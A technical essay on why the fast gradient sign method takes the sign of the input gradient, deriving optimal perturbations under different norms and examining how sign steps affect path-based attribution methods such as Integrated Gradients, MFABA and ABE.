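# The sign function in fast gradient attacks and its effect on input-gradient attributions

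## Input gradients, attribution maps and adversarial examples

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input to a machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. It takes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature the same small distance in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as an attack that takes little computation. Some methods for explaining a model's output have since adopted the sign step. Keeping only the signs may distort these explanations, because they have to divide credit among the features, while an attack needs only a direction that raises the loss.

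### The input gradient

Let x = (x₁, …, x_d) be an input with d features, such as the pixel values of an image, and let f(x) be a single number that a model computes from it. The input gradient g is the vector of partial derivatives, gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each entry is the rate at which f changes when feature i alone changes by a very small amount. For a small displacement Δ of the whole input,

f(x + Δ) ≈ f(x) + g₁Δ₁ + … + g_dΔ_d,

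or f(x) + g·Δ for short. The formula is exact when f is linear. Where f curves, it holds only near x. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train neural networks, yields all d entries in one backward pass. In training it differentiates with respect to the model's weights; here the weights stay fixed and the input varies.

The input gradient depends on the choice of f. A classifier typically produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and softmax turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p for the correct class. Attacks such as FGSM use the gradient of the loss, while explanations mostly use the gradient of a class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred the raw score when they generated images typical of a class, because a class's probability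 can also rise when other classes' scores fall.

The difference between the loss gradient and the score gradient matters little in a two-class linear model (logistic regression). For an example of the positive class, the loss gradient is a negative multiple of the score gradient, so all its signs are reversed. With more classes, the signs are not always reversed, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class i is Σⱼ pⱼ(∇zⱼ − ∇zᵢ), which mixes the gradients of all the logits. A brighter pixel may raise the score of the correct class but raise a rival's score even more, so that the loss rises too.

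Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that a classifier's logit gradients can change without affecting its predictions. Adding the same arbitrary function h(x) to every logit changes each logit gradient by ∇h, but the softmax cancels h, so the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient stay the same. Two classifiers with identical probabilities can therefore have logit gradients that differ in both sign and size. Srinivas and Fleuret do not claim that ordinary training produces such cases. Gradients of standard models do show recognisable structure, and the paper's experiments link that structure to how well the logits happen to model the data distribution. Still, a statement about the sign of "the gradient" is incomplete unless it specifies which function was differentiated.

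### Saliency maps

An attribution map gives each feature a score that is meant to say how much the feature contributed to the output. The simplest candidate is the gradient itself. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear class score, S(x) = w·x + b, in which the magnitude of each weight plausibly measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image its gradient plays the part of w. Their saliency map is accordingly

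Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|,

and for colour images they took the largest magnitude among a pixel's colour channels. They also offered a second reading, in which the map marks the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. The maps do carry information about where objects are. Using them to draw bounding boxes, with a network that had seen only image labels in training, Simonyan and colleagues reached a 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge; the winner, which was not restricted to image labels, had 29.9%.

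The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the saliency map in both absolute and signed form. The absolute value keeps only the size of each feature's effect, while the sign function keeps only its direction.

However, a gradient measures how fast the output changes at a point, not how much an input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map assigns no influence to the model's only variable. Multiplying the gradient by the input, a common variant, also gives 0.

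### Integrated Gradients and path attribution

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features. For images they suggested a black one. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the one-variable network, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the displacement is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in output. A poorly chosen baseline can make attributions misleading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that with an all-zero baseline the method fails to highlight a black object properly, because its pixels barely differ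 from the baseline and so receive almost no attribution.

The straight line is one route among many. Path attribution in general takes any smooth path γ(α) with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x, and scores feature i by

aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(α)) · γᵢ′(α) dα,

where γᵢ′ is the speed at which feature i moves. Software replaces the integral by a sum over small steps, in each of which it multiplies the feature's gradient by the feature's displacement. For Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues give a range of 20 to 300 calls to the network. The path need not start from a blank input either. Wang and colleagues describe methods that connect the input to an adversarial example.

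To compare such methods, researchers use axioms, properties that any attribution should have. Three of them matter here.

- **Sensitivity** has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, the feature must receive zero.
- **Implementation invariance** requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function, whatever their internal wiring.
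- **Completeness** requires the scores to add up to the change in output, Σᵢ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance and the second part of sensitivity. The flat network above shows that it fails the first part, and therefore also fails completeness. Path attribution satisfies implementation invariance, both parts of sensitivity, and completeness. Completeness follows from the chain rule, because the sum over features of gradient times speed is the rate at which f changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. The first part of sensitivity follows from completeness, because if only one feature differs between the endpoints, the whole change must be attributed to it.

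Completeness also expresses each attribution score in the units of the function's output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this property lets us read each score as a portion of the change in the function's value. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives meaning to both the magnitude and the sign of an attribution. A score of −0.2 means that the feature lowered the output by 0.2 along the integration path.

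The attributions depend on the path. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the endpoints fix the total but not how it is divided among the features. Take f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The straight line gives each feature ½. A path that first raises x₁ to 1 and then raises x₂ gives x₁ nothing, since the output stays at 0 while x₁ changes, and gives x₂ the full 1. Both divisions sum to 1, so both satisfy completeness, and choosing between them needs a separate justification. Sundararajan and colleagues favour the straight line because, among single paths, it alone always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values. That is a good reason to make it the default, though Sarpong and Commey note that such results fix the class of methods in advance. Wang and colleagues add that satisfying the axioms may not be enough to make an explanation useful.

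### Adversarial examples, norms and the sign function

An adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a small perturbation η that someone has chosen so as to make the model answer wrongly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, earlier work by Szegedy and others had found adversarial images that the human eye could not tell from the originals, and the same image often fooled several models with different architectures. "Small" needs a measure, and three are in common use:

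- the sum norm, ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + … + |v_d|;
- the Euclidean norm, or length, ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²);
- the max norm, ‖v‖∞, the largest of the |vᵢ|.

The vector v = (3, −4) has an L1 norm of 7, an L2 norm of 5 and a max norm of 4. A max-norm limit on the perturbation, ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε, caps the change to each feature at ε, however many features change. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated this limit by the precision of sensors. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel already discards differences below 1/255 of its range, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that.

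The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero, and it acts on each entry of a vector separately. Multiplying a number by its sign gives its absolute value, so v·sign(v) = ‖v‖₁. A sign step changes the input by ε·sign(g), and FGSM takes one such step with g as the gradient of the loss. Features with zero gradient do not change. A normalised gradient step changes the input by ε·g/‖g‖₂, so each feature moves in proportion to its gradient.

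### Insertion and deletion scores

Attribution maps can't be checked against the true contributions of the pixels in a deep network, because nobody knows them. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two automatic tests instead. One of them, the deletion score, removes pixels from the full image in order of attribution, highest first. After each removal, the model runs again and the test records the probability of the class it originally predicted. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed. With a good map, the important pixels are removed early, so the probability drops quickly and the area is small. For example, suppose an image has four regions and the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 as they are removed. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.375. A worse order might give 0.9, 0.8,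 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, with an area of 0.625.

The insertion score instead starts with an empty canvas and restores pixels, again highest-ranked first, and a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deleted pixels but a blurred copy of the image as the canvas for insertion, because sharp-edged patches on a plain background can create false evidence. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch as a balloon. The two tests are closely related when they use the same background and change one pixel per step. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) observes that inserting the k most important of d features yields the same image as deleting the d − k least important ones.

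The deletion and insertion scores use an attribution map only to rank the features. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) showed this in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* by rescaling one map into versions that ranged from diffuse to sharply focused. The versions looked very different, but the order of the features stayed the same, so the deletion and insertion scores did too. A map can therefore do well on these tests even if its magnitudes are meaningless. To test the magnitudes, Gomez and colleagues correlated each region's attribution with the change in class score when that region was removed or restored. Across eleven explanation methods and attention models on a set of bird photographs, the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.57 for removal and practically zero for restoration, between −0.12 and 0.04. None of the eleven was a plain input gradient,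 so these results do not establish how informative gradient magnitudes are.

Another weakness of the tests, which also affects rankings, is that half-erased images are unlike anything in the training data. Gomez and colleagues found that masking 40% of an image was enough to move the network's internal representation far from those of unaltered images. A drop in probability may therefore be due as much to the image being unfamiliar as to the loss of evidence.

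### Two uses of the sign, and a running example

An explanation can use the sign function at two points. Applying it to a finished attribution map replaces every score with 1, −1 or 0. A path attribution method can instead use sign steps to construct its path. The sign then determines only how the input moves, and the method still multiplies each movement by the gradient itself, so the size of the gradient still affects the result.

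A linear model with four features is enough to work through both cases:

f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1x₄.

Its gradient is g = (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1) at every input, so the calculations don't depend on the choice of input. The Euclidean length of g is 1, its sum norm is 1.6, and its sign vector is (1, −1, 1, 1).

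## Why the fast gradient attack takes the sign

FGSM takes the sign of the gradient g because the attacker may change each feature by at most ε. Under that limit, ε·sign(g) is, to a first approximation, the change that raises the loss the most. If the limit were instead on the Euclidean length of the change, the best change would be proportional to g.

### The derivation

Let J be the model's loss and g its gradient at the input x. For a small perturbation η,

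J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g·η.

The attacker has no influence on J(x), so the problem is to make g·η = g₁η₁ + … + g_dη_d as large as possible while keeping every |ηᵢ| at or below ε. Each term of the sum involves one feature only, and so does each cap, which means that the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The product gᵢηᵢ is never greater than ε|gᵢ|, and it equals ε|gᵢ| when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every feature gives

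η = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues first gave this solution for a linear model, with the weights w in place of g, and then applied it to the loss of a neural network. (For the linear model their paper prints η = sign(w), without the factor ε.)

The size of gᵢ affects how much the loss rises when feature i moves, but not how far the attacker should move it. Even a feature with a tiny gradient is worth moving the full distance, because this doesn't reduce how far the other features can move. If gᵢ is exactly 0, moving the feature doesn't change the linearised loss, so the attacker loses nothing by leaving it in place. This argument doesn't involve a bias toward large weights, which is another reason people give for using the sign.

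Pixels also have a valid range, such as 0 to 255. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, that implementations enforce this range by clipping the altered values. Because the range limits each feature separately, the attacker's best option is still to move each feature as far as allowed in the direction of the sign of its gradient.

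For logistic regression the method is exact. The loss depends on the input only through the linear score w·x + b and changes monotonically with it, so the input within the cap that has the worst score also has the highest loss. For a deep network the method is an approximation that gets less reliable as ε grows. Wiyatno and colleagues also point out that a given rise in loss may not change the predicted class.

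### Why small changes add up

If the entries of g have average magnitude m, then ‖g‖₁ = md and the gain is εmd. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where n is the number of features. For a fixed m, the gain grows with the number of features, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With many features, an attacker can therefore change the output substantially by changing each feature negligibly.

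For example, a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If the average gradient magnitude is 0.001 and ε is 0.007, moving one value raises the loss by about 0.000007. Moving all of them raises it by about 1.9, if the linear approximation holds.

The changes add up only because each one has the right sign. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that noise with zero mean has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, so it often has almost no effect. If every feature still moves by ε but with a random sign, the typical change in the loss is ε‖g‖₂. When all d entries of g have the same magnitude, this is smaller than the gain from the sign step by a factor of √d, which is 28 for the 784-pixel images in MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits.

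Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the change in output *can* grow linearly with the number of features, d. Whether it does depends on m. If a model's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√d as d increases, then md, and with it the change in output, grows only as √d.

### Why limit the largest change

The sensor-precision argument for the max norm fits the best-known example of FGSM well. Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, an image classifier, misclassify a panda as a gibbon with an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later showed that changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel could make another network, Inception v3, misclassify images.

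The argument from sensor precision does not cover the larger perturbations in the same paper. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is far above any sensor's precision. They defended the choice in a footnote, arguing that these images are essentially binary, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This defense depends on the image keeping its meaning, and it would not carry over to a photograph.

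The max norm is also a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is, because every pixel may change at once. Carlini and Wagner considered no distance metric to be a perfect measure of human perception and declined to say which was best. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) calls the penalty that a max-norm limit puts on the sum norm of the gradient unnatural, because it treats directions in the input space unequally. A max-norm limit describes a box whose sides are parallel to the feature axes, so rotating the axes changes which perturbations it allows. The axes have a physical meaning for raw pixels but may not after preprocessing that mixes the pixels, which weakens the case for capping each feature separately.

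### How the norm determines the step

Under a limit on Euclidean length, ‖η‖₂ ≤ ε, changing one feature more leaves less room to change the others, so the attacker should change each feature in proportion to its gradient. The best perturbation is then ε·g/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient step. Chan's (2020) lecture slides present this solution and the max-norm one as answers to the same maximisation problem. Under a limit on the sum norm, ‖η‖₁ ≤ ε, a unit of change counts equally towards the limit in every feature, so the attacker should change only the feature with the largest gradient.

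A single formula covers these cases. For the p-norm, ‖η‖ₚ = (Σ|ηᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), the best perturbation is

ηᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ)·(|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how strongly the gradient's magnitudes influence the step. At p = 2, the exponent is 1, and each feature moves in proportion to its gradient. As p grows without limit, the p-norm becomes the max norm and the exponent falls to 0. Any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the step depends only on the gradient's signs. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* derives FGSM in this way. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the step shrinks to 0 for every feature except the one with the largest gradient magnitude.

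*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists the best step under each of the three norms. The table applies these steps to the running example, f(x) = 0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.3x₃ + 0.1x₄, with ε = 0.1. Here the attacker wants to raise f, which stands in for the loss.

| Norm under the limit | Best step | Step in the example | Gain | Gain in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | ε·sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.16 |
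| Euclidean norm | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | (0.09, −0.03, 0.03, 0.01) | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.10 |
| Sum norm | ε on the largest entry | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.09 |

These gains do not show that the sign step is the most efficient, because each row uses a different norm to measure the budget of 0.1. The sign step has a Euclidean length of 0.2, twice the Euclidean limit, and a sum norm of 0.4.

A fair comparison applies the same max-norm cap to both steps. Scaling the gradient step so that its largest entry is 0.1 gives (0.1, −0.033, 0.033, 0.011). The gain is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.001, or about 0.111, against 0.16 for the sign step. Both steps move x₁ by the full 0.1, but the gradient step uses little of the allowed change in the other three features. If the limit is on length instead, the gradient step gains more. At length 0.2, the same as the sign step, it gains 0.2, but it moves x₁ by 0.18, which exceeds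 the max-norm cap.

The same mathematics applies to training, where the variable is the model's weights. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) shows that moving the weights by the sign of their gradient is steepest descent under the max norm, and *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that the sum norm leads to a version of coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time. The direction of steepest ascent therefore depends on the norm. It matches the gradient's direction under the Euclidean norm, which people usually assume without saying so.

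### The 2014 results and the attack's present use

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several models. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. For logistic regression on the digits 3 and 7, where the attack is exact, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

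"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" interprets the success of such a simple attack as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly around their inputs. A network of radial basis functions, which responds strongly only near particular points, supported this interpretation. It also misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. According to the paper, an attack does not need the sign. A perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the loss gradient and a large enough ε, and rotating the input by a small angle toward the gradient also worked reliably.

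These figures are now historical, but FGSM is still commonly used as a quick first test. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) calls it the most widely used adversarial evaluation method and notes that it takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) describes it as an important baseline that needs little computation and is easy to interpret. Both describe projected gradient descent (PGD) as the stronger attack. In its max-norm form, PGD takes many small sign steps, recomputes the gradient before each one, and moves the input back within ε of the original whenever a step takes it outside.

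In *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), FGSM lowered the accuracy of an image classifier, ResNet-50, from 81.48% to 17.09%, while ten steps of PGD lowered it to 2.00%, both with ε = 0.1. PGD also takes the sign, so FGSM's weakness here more likely comes from relying on one linear approximation over the whole distance than from taking the sign. FGSM also doesn't search for the smallest perturbation that works. Carlini and Wagner stress that it was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and Wiyatno and colleagues report that DeepFool, an iterative method that searches for the nearest decision boundary, found perturbations five times smaller than FGSM's on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten times smaller on ImageNet.

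Current evaluations tend to run FGSM alongside other attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses it with PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and measures accuracy for ε from 0 to 0.4 on MNIST and from 0 to 0.067 on CIFAR-10. FGSM is also still used to generate training examples with little computation. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) found that fine-tuning with PGD took 4.2 times as long as with FGSM and improved robustness by at most 1.22 percentage points.

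### Removing the sign

If the sign is best only under a max-norm cap, the attack is worth testing without it. Agarwal, Singh and Vatsa (2020), in *The Role of 'Sign' and 'Direction' of Gradient*, compared two perturbations of the same images, ε·sign(g) and ε·g. The second was an existing method, which Wiyatno and colleagues list as the Fast Gradient Value method. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-18, over several image collections and six values of ε. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent.

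| Network and images | No attack | ε = 0.05, with sign | ε = 0.05, without | ε = 0.30, with sign | ε = 0.30, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.54 | 0.20 | 42.70 | 0.00 | 26.39 |
| AlexNet, MNIST | 98.23 | 84.58 | 96.95 | 7.30 | 95.18 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.43 | 1.94 | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.01 |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 99.35 | 95.98 | 98.10 | 5.99 | 73.65 |

The sign makes a very large difference with AlexNet, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 the gap between the signed and unsigned attacks is only about two percentage points at ε = 0.05 and disappears at higher values of ε. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the unsigned gradient can also fool a network, with the advantage that its noise is imperceptible.

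However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of direction, because the same ε multiplies vectors of very different lengths. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so its sign vector has a Euclidean length of about 55 if no gradient entry is zero. The length of the raw gradient depends on the model and the image. AI Village's *The Moat for AI*, a tutorial that attacks a classifier of 3,072-value images, reports gradient lengths between 0.003 and 0.000002. Even for the longest of these, the sign step is more than 18,000 times as long as the unsigned step with the same ε. Agarwal and colleagues do not report their own networks' gradient lengths, which may have been much larger. But a difference in step length could explain much of the gap with AlexNet, as well as the fainter noise.

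The raw gradient also depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes the unsigned step ten times as long but does not change the sign step or the model's predictions. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss also shrinks toward zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, so the unsigned attack tends to change an image least when the model is most confident in the correct class. This may be why accuracy on MNIST, where both networks start above 98%, stayed so high without the sign.

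Agarwal and colleagues also reversed the attack, subtracting the step from images that the networks had misclassified. AlexNet's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 36.46% to 4.29% with a sign step of 0.02. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will fall in this direction, but computing the step requires the correct label, so the method cannot be used to classify new images.

A fairer test of direction gives both steps the same length. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* switches to normalised gradient steps and reports a much higher success rate than with the raw gradient. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) stretches the gradient to the length of the sign vector and clips the result wherever it exceeds the max-norm cap. Its attacks used ten steps with an ε of 16 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Both sign steps and rescaled gradient steps fooled the network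 under attack almost every time, but the rescaled steps worked better against other networks. Images made to fool Inception v3 also fooled Inception v4 in 29.4% of cases with sign steps and in 41.9% with rescaled gradient steps. In a variant with momentum, which accumulates gradients over several steps, clipping affected most of the pixels and the advantage of rescaling largely disappeared.

These results are consistent with the derivation, which concerns the total change within the cap and assumes a linear loss. In the running example, suppose the attacker takes ten steps, each with a Euclidean length of 0.02. After five steps the gradient version is ahead, with a gain of 0.10 against 0.08, because no feature has reached the cap. At the sixth step x₁ reaches the cap of 0.1 and stops. After ten steps the gradient version has gained 0.128 and the sign version 0.16. On a linear model the sign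 steps always end at the best point the cap allows, so the advantage Cheng and colleagues measured must come from the curvature of real networks or from differences between the network under attack and the others.

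## Whether the sign prevents a bias toward large weights

Some work on attribution also justifies the sign by claiming that a step along the gradient is biased toward the features with the largest weights and that taking the sign prevents this. The sign does make all features with non-zero gradients move equally far. However, the gradient step counts as biased only relative to a max-norm limit, and moving features equally far does not equalize their effects on the output or make the attributions fairer.

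### The claim and its source

In a short passage on the role of the sign function, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *MFABA* that the sign in an attack is "required to prevent biased training towards the direction of larger weight". MFABA is a path attribution method that moves an image by adversarial steps until the model changes its answer. Its "smooth" version uses sign steps, and its "sharp" version uses normalised gradient steps.

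An attack doesn't change the model's weights, so "training" presumably means repeatedly updating the input. "Weight" must mean the gradient, which takes the place of the weights in a deep network. On this reading, the claim is that without the sign, the features with the largest gradients would dominate the change to the input.

The passage cites Goodfellow and colleagues, but they give a different reason for using the sign, the max-norm limit. They come closest to the claim when they compare adversarial training with weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. For logistic regression, training on examples altered by FGSM makes the loss depend on ε‖w‖₁, which discourages large weights. But this concerns what the model learns, not how far an attack moves each feature. Discouraging large weights doesn't require the sign either. With a Euclidean limit, the loss would depend on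 ε‖w‖₂, which responds more to a change in a large weight than to the same change in a small one, whereas ε‖w‖₁ responds equally to both.

Attacks can also succeed without the sign. In an appendix, Goodfellow and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 network classify random noise as a chosen class by adding a multiple of the raw gradient of that class's probability. A single step worked in 75.3% of attempts on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks. MFABA's sharp version, which has no sign, scored slightly better than the smooth version on insertion and deletion in all three networks tested.

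Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present *ABE*, a software framework that combines 17 attribution methods. They look for the perturbation that changes the output most "while ensuring fairness", by which they mean that each feature moves by the same amount. They impose a max-norm limit, derive the sign step from it, and conclude that the sign promotes fairness.

A max-norm limit only caps how far each feature can move, so it allows a step that moves one feature and leaves the others in place. The features move equally far only because the output changes most when each one moves by the full amount allowed, and the derivation doesn't use the idea of fairness.

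The ABE paper cites *Iterative Search Attribution for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) for the idea of fairness. The cited abstract describes a method that clips relatively unimportant features and uses a scale parameter to make the features in each iteration more significant than those in the last. This treats features differently according to their importance, which is hard to reconcile with moving them all equally.

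### What counts as a bias

A gradient step moves each feature in proportion to its gradient, and the argument starts from this fact. The MFABA paper gives the example of two pixels with gradients of 0.01 and 0.71. A gradient step moves the second pixel 71 times as far as the first, while a sign step moves both the same distance.

We can call the gradient step biased only if we know what the right step is. Under a Euclidean limit, the gradient step is already the best one, so there is no bias to correct. Under a max-norm limit, it gains less than the sign step, so it is inefficient, but calling it "biased" can only mean that it differs from the sign step.

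The equal movement comes from the cap, since clipping a gradient step also produces it. In the running example, the gradient is (0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.1). If the attacker moves the input by this whole vector and then clips every change to at most 0.1 in size, the resulting change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the same as the sign step. Any long enough gradient step gives this result after clipping, as long as no entry of the gradient is zero.

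Papers on attacks use "bias" in the opposite sense. Cheng and colleagues treat the gradient as the direction of fastest increase in Euclidean space and call the sign's departure from it a bias. In their example, a gradient of 0.5 in one direction and 0.1 in the other becomes a step with equal parts of both, which is 33.7° away from the gradient. They add that attacks under a Euclidean limit do not have this distortion. The two uses of "bias" are compatible because they assume different norms.

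### Equal movement and unequal effect

The sign makes the features move equally far, but those with larger gradients still change the output more. To a first approximation, feature i changes the output by its gradient times its displacement, which is ε|gᵢ| after a sign step. These contributions add up to a total gain of ε‖g‖₁.

The table compares three steps in the running example. Each raises the output f by 0.16 in total.

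| Step | Movement of x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Contribution of each to the rise in f |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the gradient | 0.144, −0.048, 0.048, 0.016 | 0.130, 0.014, 0.014, 0.002 |
| Sign step | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.03, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Inversely proportional to the gradient | 0.044, −0.133, 0.133, 0.4 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |

With the gradient step, x₁ contributes 81 times as much as x₄, because each input's gradient sets how far the input moves and is then multiplied by that distance. With the sign step, both inputs move the same distance, so the ratio falls to 9. The sign therefore reduces the dominance of large gradients but does not remove it.

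For all features to contribute equally, each would have to move in inverse proportion to its gradient. This is a poor way to attack or explain a model, because a pixel with almost no influence on the output would have to change enormously, and the linear approximation would soon fail.

### Equal movement and fair credit

Even if equal movement were desirable, it would not necessarily make the attributions fairer. For a linear model, path attribution gives each feature its gradient times its displacement, so the last column of the table also shows the attributions. In each of the three rows, they add up to the change in output and correctly describe how the features produced it. The rows differ because the three steps lead to different inputs, so each row describes a different change. For a linear model, every path between the same start and end points gives the same attributions, with or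 without the sign.

The fairness of an attribution depends on how it divides a given change in output among the features. The ABE paper uses the word in this sense when it describes Shapley values as a theoretically fair way to distribute contributions. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the change a feature makes, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the running example, if every feature goes from 0 to 1, the Shapley values are 0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The features move equally far but rightly receive very different credit, since they affect the output differently.

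The two fundamental axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, sensitivity and implementation invariance, do not require equal movement either. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in the ABE paper that any method of updating the input can in theory satisfy the attribution axioms. They recommend adversarial steps for efficiency, because these steps change the output a lot while changing the input little.

The requirement closest to fairness is that two features with the same role and the same values should receive equal credit. Sign steps and gradient steps both preserve this symmetry. When the two features start from the same value, their gradients are equal, so either kind of step moves them equally far and their values stay equal.

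Gradient-based attribution also favours large gradients by design. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) states the underlying assumption, that features with larger gradient magnitudes matter more to the model's prediction, and tests it by removing features and retraining the model to compare the top-ranked features with the bottom-ranked ones. If the assumption holds for a given model, giving more credit to large gradients is correct. If it fails, sign steps do not fix the problem, because the method still multiplies each displacement by the gradient.

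### Dependence on units

Whether two features move equally far depends on their units. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each metre of a person's height. If we express height in centimetres instead and adjust the model to keep its predictions the same, the gradient falls to 0.02 per centimetre. Its sign does not change, so an attack with a step size of 0.1 still changes the height value by 0.1. But that is now 0.1 centimetres instead of 0.1 metres, and it raises the output by 0.002 instead of 0.2.

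A step proportional to the raw gradient depends on the units even more. With a multiplier of 0.1, it moves the height by 0.2 metres in the first version and by 0.002 centimetres in the second, which is a ten-thousandth of the distance. Taking the sign removes the factor of a hundred that comes from the gradient, but not the factor of a hundred that comes from the length of the unit. This is an advantage, but whether the step treats features equally still depends on how the data were recorded.

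Integrated Gradients avoids the problem as long as the baseline represents the same physical height in both versions. Changing from metres to centimetres makes the displacement a hundred times larger and the gradient a hundred times smaller, so their product is unchanged. The method doesn't need a single step size for all features, because the baseline and the input determine how far each feature moves.

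Equal movement has a clear meaning for raw pixels because they share a common scale, but preprocessing can change that. *Attribution Mask* (2021) normalises the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 separately for each colour channel, with standard deviations of 0.267 for red, 0.256 for green and 0.276 for blue. A sign step on the normalised images therefore changes the original brightness of blue about 8% more than that of green. This difference is small, but it would be much larger in a table that lists a person's age in years and income in dollars.

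Comparing values of ε also requires caution, because they can be on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε on MNIST as a fraction of the pixel range. On CIFAR-10, they used an ε of 0.1 on preprocessed data with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

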